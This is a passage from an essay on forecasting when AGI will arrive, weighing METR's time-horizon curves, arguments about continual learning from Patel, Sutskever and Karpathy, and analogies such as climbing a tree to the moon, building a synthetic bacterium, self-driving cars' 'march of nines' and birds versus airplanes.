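Two weeks after the assessment, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the famous curves badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses the success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for tasks their own staff gave to AI. He finds that AI can handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting in AI's favor for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates derived from METR's benchmark are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

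Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast, as Naam acknowledges. That still leaves a factor of three or four, which may well come from the messiness of real work that Witkin and Lee had both warned about.

Exponential growth would turn this large gap into a modest delay, as with the estimates of the brain's computing power. A factor of 41 is 5.4 doublings, which would take about 19 months at the latest pace. More importantly, Naam claims that the horizon inside OpenAI is growing much more slowly than the horizon on the benchmark, and that the gap is therefore widening.

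OpenAI's own figures give a more mixed picture. From March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to those two groups gives only a rough answer, but an interesting one:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
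| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's latest figure but faster than its original one. At 80% success, it barely changed. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, so whether they are improving exponentially depends partly on the success rate required. The 80% estimates are less certain because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group.

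People who trust the benchmarks can reply that workplace data is biased too, because staff give AI harder and vaguer work as it improves, which holds the success rate down. Defenders of short timelines also point out that several different measures agree. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania finds Naam persuasive but quotes a critic who says METR's chart, a broad index of benchmark scores and a set of AI research tasks all show rapid exponential growth. But all three come from tests with well-defined answers, so their agreement does little to answer Naam. Naam's data is more relevant to forecasting when AI will take over office work, while METR's longer record is a better guide to how fast the underlying ability has grown.

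### Where the curve ends

No point on an exponential curve obviously marks AGI. Someone who defines AGI as a horizon of one working month will get an earlier date than someone who defines it as a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The two horizons are 3.6 doublings apart, which is 14 months if each doubling takes four months and 25 months if each takes seven. Someone who thinks AGI requires good judgment about which projects are worth doing can't get a date from a chart of software tasks, however long the tasks are.

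The shape of the curve also depends on the unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, in the way that each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so a claim that AI is improving exponentially is partly a claim about the chosen scale. For example, suppose that a long task is a series of one-hour steps, and that a single mistake ruins it. To have a 50% chance of finishing:

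- a one-hour task, a model must get 50% of steps right;
- a ten-hour task, it must get 93.3% right;
- a hundred-hour task, it must get 99.3% right.

The horizon grows tenfold each time, while the success rate per step rises by 43 points and then by 6. For the same models, a graph of the horizon would show exponential growth and a graph of the success rate would show progress leveling off. The horizon is probably more useful for deciding what to delegate, but neither measure is the true amount of intelligence.

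The early part of a curve also cannot show when growth will level off. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. In the simplest model, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still at 99% of its original rate, so the curve looks almost perfectly exponential. Some exponential trends do last. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which held for more than 50 years.

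A prediction that growth will level off is more useful when it gives a cause. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written after the January revision, attributes the recent pace partly to reinforcement learning, which began as a tiny share of developers' spending on computation. Raising that share from 1% to 50% allows a 50-fold increase in spending on reinforcement learning, but after that the share can at most double, and further growth must come from bigger budgets or better chips. The post therefore predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal reported the same pace in November 2026, so the slowdown had not yet begun.

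## AI as a learner that lacks something people have

The comparisons with a student, an employee, a brain and a curve mostly imply that AI needs more of what it already has. People who expect AGI later often compare AI to a human learner instead, to argue that AI lacks an ability people have. If they are right, current trends could continue for years without leading to AGI.

### The saxophone pupil

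Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast on which AI researchers often argue about timelines. His June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) describes an odd way to teach the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Patel instead imagines a teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced, and no pupil learns to play, however good the notes get.

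Each pupil stands for a new session with a language model, and the notes stand for the prompt, the text the user gives it. Using a model doesn't change its weights, so the user can improve only the prompt. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten at these tasks. They improved within a session. After he had rewritten several bad paragraphs, the model's suggestions for the next one were good, but the improvement didn't carry over to the next session.

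A human editor would have kept the improvement. Researchers call lasting improvement from experience after deployment "continual learning". Patel thought it mattered so much that he estimated less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared if AI progress had stopped in June 2025.

The saxophone suits Patel's argument because playing it depends on muscles and hearing, which are hard to describe in words. Much office work depends on facts and preferences that people can write down. Patel concedes that written summaries work better in software engineering, where most of the work is text, though he found that a coding tool would sometimes undo an improvement because its summary left out the reason for it. The comparison also omits the developer, who can use one model's failures to train the next.

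Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people at work mostly learn by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. He thinks AI is worse than people at judging its own work and at learning a lot from each example, but considers these differences of degree. If models could learn as efficiently as people, using about as much computation as a brain, developers would already have enough chips to train something vastly superhuman. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many.

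### Two students and a 15-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was puzzled that models did so well on tests and yet made silly mistakes. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he offered an explanation by comparing two students. One spends 10,000 hours practicing for programming contests, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so.

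The comparison is about narrow reinforcement learning. Developers have to choose which tasks a model practices, and Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration from the tests they want a new model to do well on. Producing training data has since become an industry, which *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts at $10 billion. Companies hire experts to build simulated workplaces for tasks as specific as buying a foreign firm with borrowed money, and AI developers buy thousands of these simulations.

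When Patel asked what the second student had that the first lacked, Sutskever called it the "it" factor, which doesn't explain the gap. The comparison also implies a tradeoff that models don't face. For a person, 10,000 hours of practice is about five years of full-time work, which leaves much less time to learn anything else, but a developer can give one model the equivalent in each of a thousand subjects. And in mathematics, heavy practice on contest problems has helped models with famous open problems, which is more than most people would expect of the first student.

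Sutskever also argues that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because nobody can do every job. People have a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go. He therefore proposes a different goal, a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who is brilliant and eager but knows little and still has to learn to be a doctor or a programmer. A forecaster who accepts this definition has to give two dates, one for when the learner is built and a later one for when it has learned the work. The second might follow quickly because, as Patel points out, copies working in different jobs could combine what they had learned.

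### The teenage driver

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has often pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. (Sutskever, making the same point to Patel, said 10 hours.) The comparison is about how much data a learner needs, and driverless cars have needed far more.

The usual reply is that the teenager had a head start. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has spent about 100,000 hours looking at the world by age 17 (17 × 365 × 16), so the driving lessons are more like a brief final stage of training. Evolution may have helped too, and Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. But he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them very well. He concludes that people may have a better general method of learning.

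The size of the human genome is another reason to doubt that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. By Cotra's figures, the genome holds about 6 billion bits, while the brain has more than 3 × 10¹⁴ connections. That is less than one bit for every 50,000 connections, so evolution can't have recorded a brain's knowledge the way pretraining records a model's in its weights. Patel has argued that evolution instead found a method for acquiring knowledge. On that view, evolution's closest counterpart in AI is the decades of research that produced today's training methods.

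A teenager learning to drive can also tell how it is going without waiting for a grade. Reinforcement learning in its simplest form scores only the finished attempt. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem 100 times and gets the right answer three times. Training then strengthens every step of those three attempts, including any wrong turns. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields a single number. Sutskever expects developers to train models to judge their progress partway, as a chess player who loses a piece knows it is bad without waiting for the game to end. He thinks this would speed up learning but would not fix the deeper problem that models generalize much worse than people.

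### Ghosts and animals

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that AI developers are building ghosts, not animals. Willison (2025) traces the comparison to Karpathy's earlier blog post *Animals vs Ghosts*. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because evolution has built in the ability, whereas language models start by imitating what people have put on the internet. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that nobody knows how to run. If he is right, there is no reason to expect AI to acquire abilities in the same order as animals or children, or at the same relative speeds.

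Karpathy still compares models to people when he explains memory. What a model learned in training is like a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, while the text in its current session, called the context, is like working memory. That is why a model answers questions about a book much better when the user pastes in the chapter. Patel calculated the difference for a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The model's weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, while it stores 320 kilobytes for each token of context, about 35 million times as much.

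People seem to turn some of the day's working memory into lasting knowledge while they sleep. Karpathy says models have no equivalent. He can imagine one in which a model would review what had happened, create practice material from it and train a small set of weights for each user.

### Dates for a missing ability

When nobody knows how to build an ability, forecasters have to rely on judgment to predict when it will arrive. Karpathy expected AI agents that could do an employee's job to take about a decade to build, and he said this was an intuition from some 15 years in the field.

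In his June 2025 essay, Patel gave two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- By 2028, AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week.
- By 2032, AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

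He based the tax date on another comparison. He thought AI was as good at operating a computer as GPT-2 had been at language, and that doing the taxes would take the equivalent of GPT-4. The gap between those two models was four years, which would give 2029, but he thought that better starting models and more researchers might make up for a shortage of training data. For 2032 he had even less to go on. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, but seven years is a long time, and seven years earlier GPT-1 had only just come out. (The same year, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 on the Limitless Podcast.)

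Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that their only serious disagreement was about continual learning, which he thought had an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first and then speed up AI research so much that ideas that would otherwise have come in 2032 would arrive within months. In his scenario, developers begin with a clumsy version of continual learning, retraining their models on recent work every week and later every day.

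Six months later, Patel (2025) rejected this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, comparing it to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that had defeated people for most of a century. He also saw a contradiction in AI companies paying experts to train models to use Excel. He thought there was little point in this if models would soon learn on the job, and that if they wouldn't, AGI was not close.

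Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replied in the essay that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and has other small tasks, and that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each task. He expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

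### Notes, long contexts and memory in 2026

AI may not need to learn as people do if it can read its notes quickly enough. Dario Amodei took roughly this view in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Amodei expects learning within the context to fall between a person's short-term and long-term learning. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with an adapter that preserved its reasoning. This lends his view some support, because it suggests that better use of the context can make up for a lot, at least within a single task.

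Storing months of experience this way is harder. At 320 kilobytes a token, a million tokens of context would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the space of Llama 3's 70 billion weights at two bytes each. By Aschenbrenner's estimate of how fast people think, a million tokens is only about four weeks of work. Some newer models save computation by consulting only part of the context at each step. Summaries save much more, but they can leave out a detail that matters later. Notes have an advantage over learning in the weights, because a company can give its old notes to a new model. Zvi asks what would happen to a model's learning when it was reset every couple of months, and anything learned in the old weights might be lost.

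Patel did not think anyone had closed the gap by late 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) noted on November 24 that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but could not be his video editor. He also said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything and that its weak learning made it less productive. This is one customer's judgment, but he had been trying to hand over that kind of work for well over a year. Models had nevertheless made enormous progress without the missing ability.

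### The avalanche

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, dated November 13, Patel (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous three months. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He also expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

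Part of his evidence was that AI already seemed to be speeding up AI research, as METR had just concluded about Anthropic. But the main comparison was with mathematics, where the change had been very fast. In Patel's telling, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high school competition in 2024. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, were solving minor open problems by early 2026, and then solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. (He makes the climb look a little steeper than it was, given how well the best models already did on the MATH benchmark in 2024.)

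His argument runs as follows:

1. Where a computer can check the answers and a model can practice thousands of times, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.
2. AI research is like this, because researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient or a model more capable.
3. Much of the progress in AI comes from persistence and from combining known ideas, which current models are unusually good at. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. One of his friends, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier.
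4. Automated researchers would therefore make progress much faster than people do, and the gains would spread to other kinds of work.

For the last step, Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel's estimate that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. Patel assumes it would think 10 times as fast and never stop. A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so these assumptions give a factor of 42, close to his estimate. But he expects progress to speed up by much less than 50 times. In his replies to critics, he imagines fitting the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, about six years' worth, into one year.

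Patel still thought models learned poorly, as in his saxophone pupil comparison, but he no longer thought they had to learn well before they could automate AI research. His new forecast depends on an argument he had compared to a joke in December 2025, that AI that learns poorly could discover how to build AI that learns well. The date moved less than the announcement implied. In June 2025 he had given an even chance that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032, and had written that such an AI might become superintelligent quite rapidly.

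### Whether mathematics is typical

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that AI had mastered only part of mathematics. In his view, the most important work has been inventing new fields, such as probability theory, which let people ask questions they could not have stated before. Choosing questions is also difficult, because the statements that would fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe, and almost none of them are interesting. Ord saw very little evidence that AI could invent fields or choose good questions. There are no good benchmarks for asking good questions, so developers lack a way to train models to do it.

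Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. He also argued that they matter less in AI research. Mathematicians mostly want to understand things, so a long list of solved problems is worth little to them in itself, whereas an AI company will use a training method that works even if nobody understands why. This is a good reply to Ord, and it suggests that AI's record in mathematics understates how well it would do in AI research, where the work it finds hardest is less important.

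But researchers also have to decide what to measure. Cindy Wu objected that much of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. Patel suggested measures such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. These are reasonable, but they don't show that AI can come up with good measures itself. The useless tests that models designed for METR suggest it can't yet.

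Checking an idea is also harder in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a written proof, but researchers often have to train a model to find out whether a new method works, and results from small experiments may not hold in large ones. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes a similar point about the sciences, predicting that AI will take over subjects that rely on pure deduction before it takes over physics, where experiments have to decide between theories. AI research is somewhere in between, since its experiments run on computers but use a lot of expensive chips.

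Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, has called mathematics particularly easy for AI because it is a closed system with rules, like chess. If so, AI's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how it will do in other fields. The mathematician David Bessis disagrees in *The fall of the theorem economy*. As *An Interactive Reading* explains, chess is a finite game with an optimal strategy, and mathematics isn't. This difference makes AI's achievement more impressive, but it doesn't make work in other subjects easier to check.

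Even if AI automates AI research, the results might not carry over to other jobs. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias, 2026), the economist Robin Hanson notes that a country could do quite well by training its students only in mathematics and giving the best of them the most important jobs, because people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other things well. But a country that trained its people only in mathematics and then sold mathematical advice to the world would not get rich. Hanson thinks AI is closer to the second country, because it has had little success in most jobs outside programming.

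Patel once made the mistake that Hanson warns about. In *AI and the future of math*, a June 2026 interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, Patel recalls asking Sanderson three years earlier whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would be AGI. Sanderson said it would be just another benchmark, and he was right. Patel then asks whether there could still be many tasks that AI can't automate even after it solves a Millennium Prize problem. Within months AI had solved one, and there were still many tasks it couldn't automate.

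The new forecast did not settle the argument. Ord had told Wiblin (2026) in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Two weeks after the avalanche essay, Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil on Patel's podcast. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo saw more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. But he expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, by 2027, which would narrow one of the gaps Patel still sees between models and people.

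## Projects whose remaining distance cannot be seen

Some people doubt that anyone can list what AI still lacks, unlike those who name a specific gap such as continual learning. They compare AI to projects that move quickly towards a destination at an unknown distance. In the formula time left = remaining distance ÷ speed, they accept that the speed is high but reject every figure for the distance.

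### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known of these comparisons in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the research institute RAND. Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards flying to the moon. The climber does get closer to the moon, and could report steady gains all the way up.

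One of his examples was machine translation. In 1954 a researcher produced the first mechanical dictionary, which looked up words one at a time, and many people in the field thought a working translator was close. Ten years and about $16 million of US government money later, researchers had solved many easy problems, but programs still couldn't pick the right meaning of a word from its context.

Dreyfus went further than saying that the distance was unknown. He argued that major advances in some areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only prototype. He was right that good translation was a long way off but wrong about what it needed. Neural networks borrow loosely from the brain, but they run on ordinary digital computers. (The moon turned out to be four years away.)

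The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the comparison in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She credits it to Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, in whose version the climber is a monkey. She writes that when a machine does something amazing in one narrow area, people often assume the whole field is that much nearer to general AI. Her examples include Deep Blue and GPT-3, both of which people hailed as a step towards something much bigger.

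Five years later, those two examples look very different, because Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside chess, whereas OpenAI built on GPT-3 to produce far more capable models. People had made much the same claim about both systems, but it fairly described only one of them.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests judging whether an AI result is progress toward AGI by looking at how the machine achieved it. Deep Blue mostly showed that a computer could win at chess without techniques that work elsewhere. AlphaGo used fairly general methods, so Yudkowsky treated it as better evidence of progress. This helps in judging whether a step is in the right direction, but not how many steps are left.

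### Building a bacterium from scratch

Some critics of short timelines make the same complaint about comparing AI to a child, a student, an employee or a brain. They accept that progress is fast, that researchers can abandon dead ends, that AI can speed up AI research, and that investors will keep paying for it. But a forecaster can't get a date from any of this without also knowing how much of what AGI requires already exists. A child already has whatever it needs to become an adult, and a student only has to keep studying. In the critics' view, AGI requires a body of ideas that nobody has found yet, whose size is unknown but probably large. None of the four comparisons suggests that these ideas are missing. The comparisons also obscure that a machine can match a person's result by a completely different method.

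In another proposed comparison, AGI is to the human mind as a synthetic bacterium is to a natural one. The task is to build from scratch something that works very differently from any natural bacterium but can do everything one does, including growing, dividing, repairing itself, avoiding poisons, competing for food and evolving.

Biologists can read a bacterium's entire genome, but this doesn't enable them to design a different organism that works on the same principles. Similarly, a complete map of a brain's connections wouldn't enable anyone to design a mind. Repeating evolution instead would take far too long. A designer should have less work to do than evolution did, because much of a genome is redundant, damaged or arbitrary. But nobody can tell in advance which parts a designer could leave out, so knowing that some can be skipped doesn't show how much work remains.

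Remaining distance is even harder to judge when a project copies something that already works. In 2010 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled a bacterium's genome from chemically made pieces of DNA and put it into a cell, which lived. In 2016 they deleted much of the DNA, leaving the smallest genome of any organism that could reproduce by itself. The scientists had copied the genes from nature, so their success is weak evidence that anyone could design a living cell, even though it makes synthetic life seem close. The critics think the same is true of language models. A model that writes a working program can program, but it learned from a huge amount of code written by people.

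Smaller advances are just as hard to measure. Suppose a chemist invents a fatty molecule that forms tiny bubbles, which then split in two. A video of this would look more like life than anything before it, and the invention would surely be some progress, but nobody could say whether it was 1% or 20% of the way to a living cell. If a skeptic had said that synthetic cells couldn't digest fructose, someone might soon publish a droplet that could. The skeptic would then have to name another shortcoming and would seem to be moving the goalposts, even though the droplet was nowhere near alive.

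This is a good account of why test scores are hard to turn into a distance. The part about copying is weaker, because the Venter Institute's cell did nothing that natural bacteria can't do, whereas AI systems have solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so they can't have copied the answers. A critic could reply that the systems combined published ideas, but plenty of human research does that too.

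The claim that the missing part is "probably large" also needs its own evidence. Nobody has built a bacterium from scratch, so anyone who compares AI to that project has chosen one with a lot left to discover. The critics concede that the comparison is far from perfect, partly because biologists understand genomes better than anyone understands minds. The comparison illustrates what it would be like to have a lot of unseen work left, but it isn't evidence that AI is in that position.

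### An ocean of unknown width

In *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, the software engineer Steve Newman compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which can travel at full speed for days and still be far from land. People usually argue instead about whether AI is a speedboat dashing across a lake or a rowboat whose tired rower has a long way to go.

He thinks the ocean looks narrower than it is because people test AI only on tasks it can attempt. Suppose a robot that can only follow plans prepared in advance wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It might seem likely to win everything else soon, even though it can't react to anyone and has never faced an opponent, as in wrestling, or worked with a teammate. Similarly, nobody in 2024 was scoring chatbots on managing a room full of third-graders.

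Newman had explained a year earlier, in *The AI Progress Paradox*, how a destination can seem to retreat as a project advances. With some problems, people discover the later difficulties only after they have solved the earlier ones. The effect on a date can be dramatic. Suppose a project looks 10 years from completion at its current speed:

- If each mile covered reveals another half a mile, it will take 20 years.
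- If each mile reveals another 0.9 miles, it will take 100 years.
- If each mile reveals another full mile, it will never get any closer.

If AI were like these projects, we would expect forecasters to keep moving their dates later. But in 2026, Cotra, Lifland and Patel each found that they had either underestimated the speed of progress or predicted a milestone too late. This is evidence against the idea that the goal keeps getting further away, though it doesn't rule out a difficulty that nobody has reached yet.

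### The march of nines

Newman's main example is the self-driving car. A 2007 contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, set off a multibillion-dollar race to build one. Sixteen years later, driverless cars had covered millions of miles, but Newman judged that they still weren't ready for widespread use. Engineers couldn't learn how a car would cope with windblown trash until it could stay in its lane, or with fire crews until it had driven far enough to meet some. One car drove into wet concrete. People also confused the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that they would.

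Public forecasts for self-driving cars were far too early. Mitchell quotes a 2016 prediction that 10 million would be on the road by 2020, and Elon Musk's 2019 promise of over a million within a year.

Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described this history to Patel in October 2025. In about 2014 a friend at Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. He now says he is unimpressed by demonstrations. A system that works 90% of the time has only one "nine", while 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. He says each nine takes the same amount of work, and he calls this a "march of nines". He thinks Tesla got through two or three in his five years there.

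These figures are enough for a rough calculation. Patel mentioned that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles. Suppose that the car in a good demonstration makes one every 10 miles. To match a person, it has to make mistakes 40,000 times less often:

log₁₀(40,000) ≈ 4.6 nines

At two or three nines every five years, that takes about 8 to 11.5 years, so counting from 2014, the car would be ready between 2022 and 2025. Waymo's driverless service began in San Francisco in 2022 and reached Los Angeles in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The match is partly luck, because the 10 miles is a guess and Karpathy didn't say whether he measures his nines per mile, per trip or some other way. But anyone who did this calculation in 2015 would have had good reason to doubt the forecasts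 for 2020.

Driverless taxis are now ordinary in parts of the United States. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas and has announced plans for London and Tokyo. The Los Angeles Times notes that crashes have increased as the fleet has grown, but that Waymo reports fewer per million miles each year since 2023.

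The cars still stay within fixed zones. In the fall of 2026, Waymo added almost 250 square miles to its zones in five regions (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*), but passengers still couldn't take its cars to Los Angeles International Airport.

Karpathy would not call this finished, because to him self-driving means that people no longer need a driver's license. He also told Patel that the cars were uneconomical and that remote staff helped them more than passengers might expect. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, has published accounts that fit his point about cost. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though those figures also cover other businesses.

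How long driverless cars take to develop therefore depends on the start and end points chosen. About eight years passed between Karpathy's ride and the first public driverless service in San Francisco, but getting from the first demonstrations in the 1980s to a world without driver's licenses will take more than forty. People who concluded from the missed deadlines of 2020 that driverless cars were still far off were also wrong, because the service grew tenfold soon after Newman said it was not ready.

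Patel raised two objections to treating self-driving as a guide to the rest of AI. First, crashes do unusually serious harm, whereas most jobs can tolerate some errors. Karpathy agreed about casual programming but pointed out that one mistake in important software can expose the personal data of millions of people. Second, developers of self-driving cars spent much of the decade getting the cars to see reliably and apply common sense. Newer models get a lot of these abilities from their general training, so giving AI a new job might be more like sending a working car to a new city.

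Karpathy doubted that so much came without extra work. But Waymo has expanded to new cities fairly quickly. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that it served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 15 by October. If other kinds of work follow this pattern, AI could take many years to do its first job reliably, and the next ten could come quickly.

### Birds and airplanes

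Flight is the standard example of engineers succeeding without understanding how nature does it. Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), published four years before *AI 2027*, uses it to imagine an argument in the late 1800s. An optimist predicts that people will fly within a few years of building engines as powerful for their weight as bird muscle. A pessimist replies that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, that how air flows between feathers may matter, and that evolution needed billions of generations. Much of the pessimist's argument was reasonable, but the optimist was right. Kokotajlo's graph of historical engines shows the first airplanes appearing around when engines matched bird muscle.

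In his view, the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AGI is difficult, because evolution produces intricate, efficient designs even where crude ones would work. A brain ten times as large would need ten times as much energy and have trouble fitting through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times as long would give predators more chances to kill the child. Engineers don't have these constraints, and they can use extra power to make up for missing insight. Even a very clumsy aircraft could fly if its engines were 100 times as powerful for their weight. In AI, computation plays the role of engine power, and his milestone is a network as big as a human brain that trains for a human lifetime, much like Cotra's lifetime anchor.

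The argument Kokotajlo rejects is that brains have some important property, nobody knows how to reproduce it, and so AGI is not near. He thinks a good version must also show two things:

1. AGI can't do without the property.
2. Researchers won't find it soon after they have enough computation.

This is a useful test for the debate over continual learning. Patel used the analogy of a saxophone pupil to argue for both points, and he changed his forecast when he stopped believing that AI needed continual learning to automate AI research.

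Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and would like someone to study other cases in which people tried to build what nature had already made. The synthetic bacterium is one such case, and so far it counts against his view. But the two projects have very different standards for success. An airplane has to carry people through the air, but it doesn't have to land on a branch, find its own food or lay eggs. The synthetic bacterium has to do everything a natural one does. AI that transforms the economy might only need to meet a limited standard like the airplane's, while AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work would face one closer to the bacterium's. People who seem to disagree about how far away AGI is may therefore be thinking of different kinds of AI.

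In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares the arrival of deep learning to the moment when engines became powerful enough for airplanes. He expects today's AI to change the world as much as airplanes did. But he likens human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no airplane can reach, however good it gets. Getting there takes rockets, which work on different principles, and he thinks nobody has invented AI's equivalent of the rocket.

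In the analogy, no one knows how strong the gravity is either. Brooks points out that chemical rockets probably couldn't reach orbit if Earth were twice as wide, and that two hundred years ago nobody could have worked out whether such rockets would get people to the Moon.

Brooks says he chose his analogy to fit beliefs he already held. Not knowing the strength of the gravity doesn't support his conclusion that human-level AI is "a long, long time" away, because the gravity could turn out to be weak. People can also use the history of flight to support almost any date. If the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition corresponds to the Wright brothers' flight in 1903, the Moon landing, 66 years later, corresponds to 2078. If AGI corresponds to the airplane itself, it should arrive within a few years of there being enough computation. We can't determine which comparison is right by studying airplanes.

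### Fifty years away

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Few people were better placed than Wright and Fermi to predict these breakthroughs. Yudkowsky uses the examples to show that a breakthrough can also be close when people can't tell how far away it is. He argues that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two.

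He also thinks researchers judge the distance by how hard their work is with current tools, although the tools keep improving. In 2017 he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

At one conference, most of a panel of leading researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely wouldn't do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One said a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said a score of 80% or 90% on a test of everyday reasoning, when the best systems scored 50% or 60%. Within a few months, a paper reported 70% on that test.

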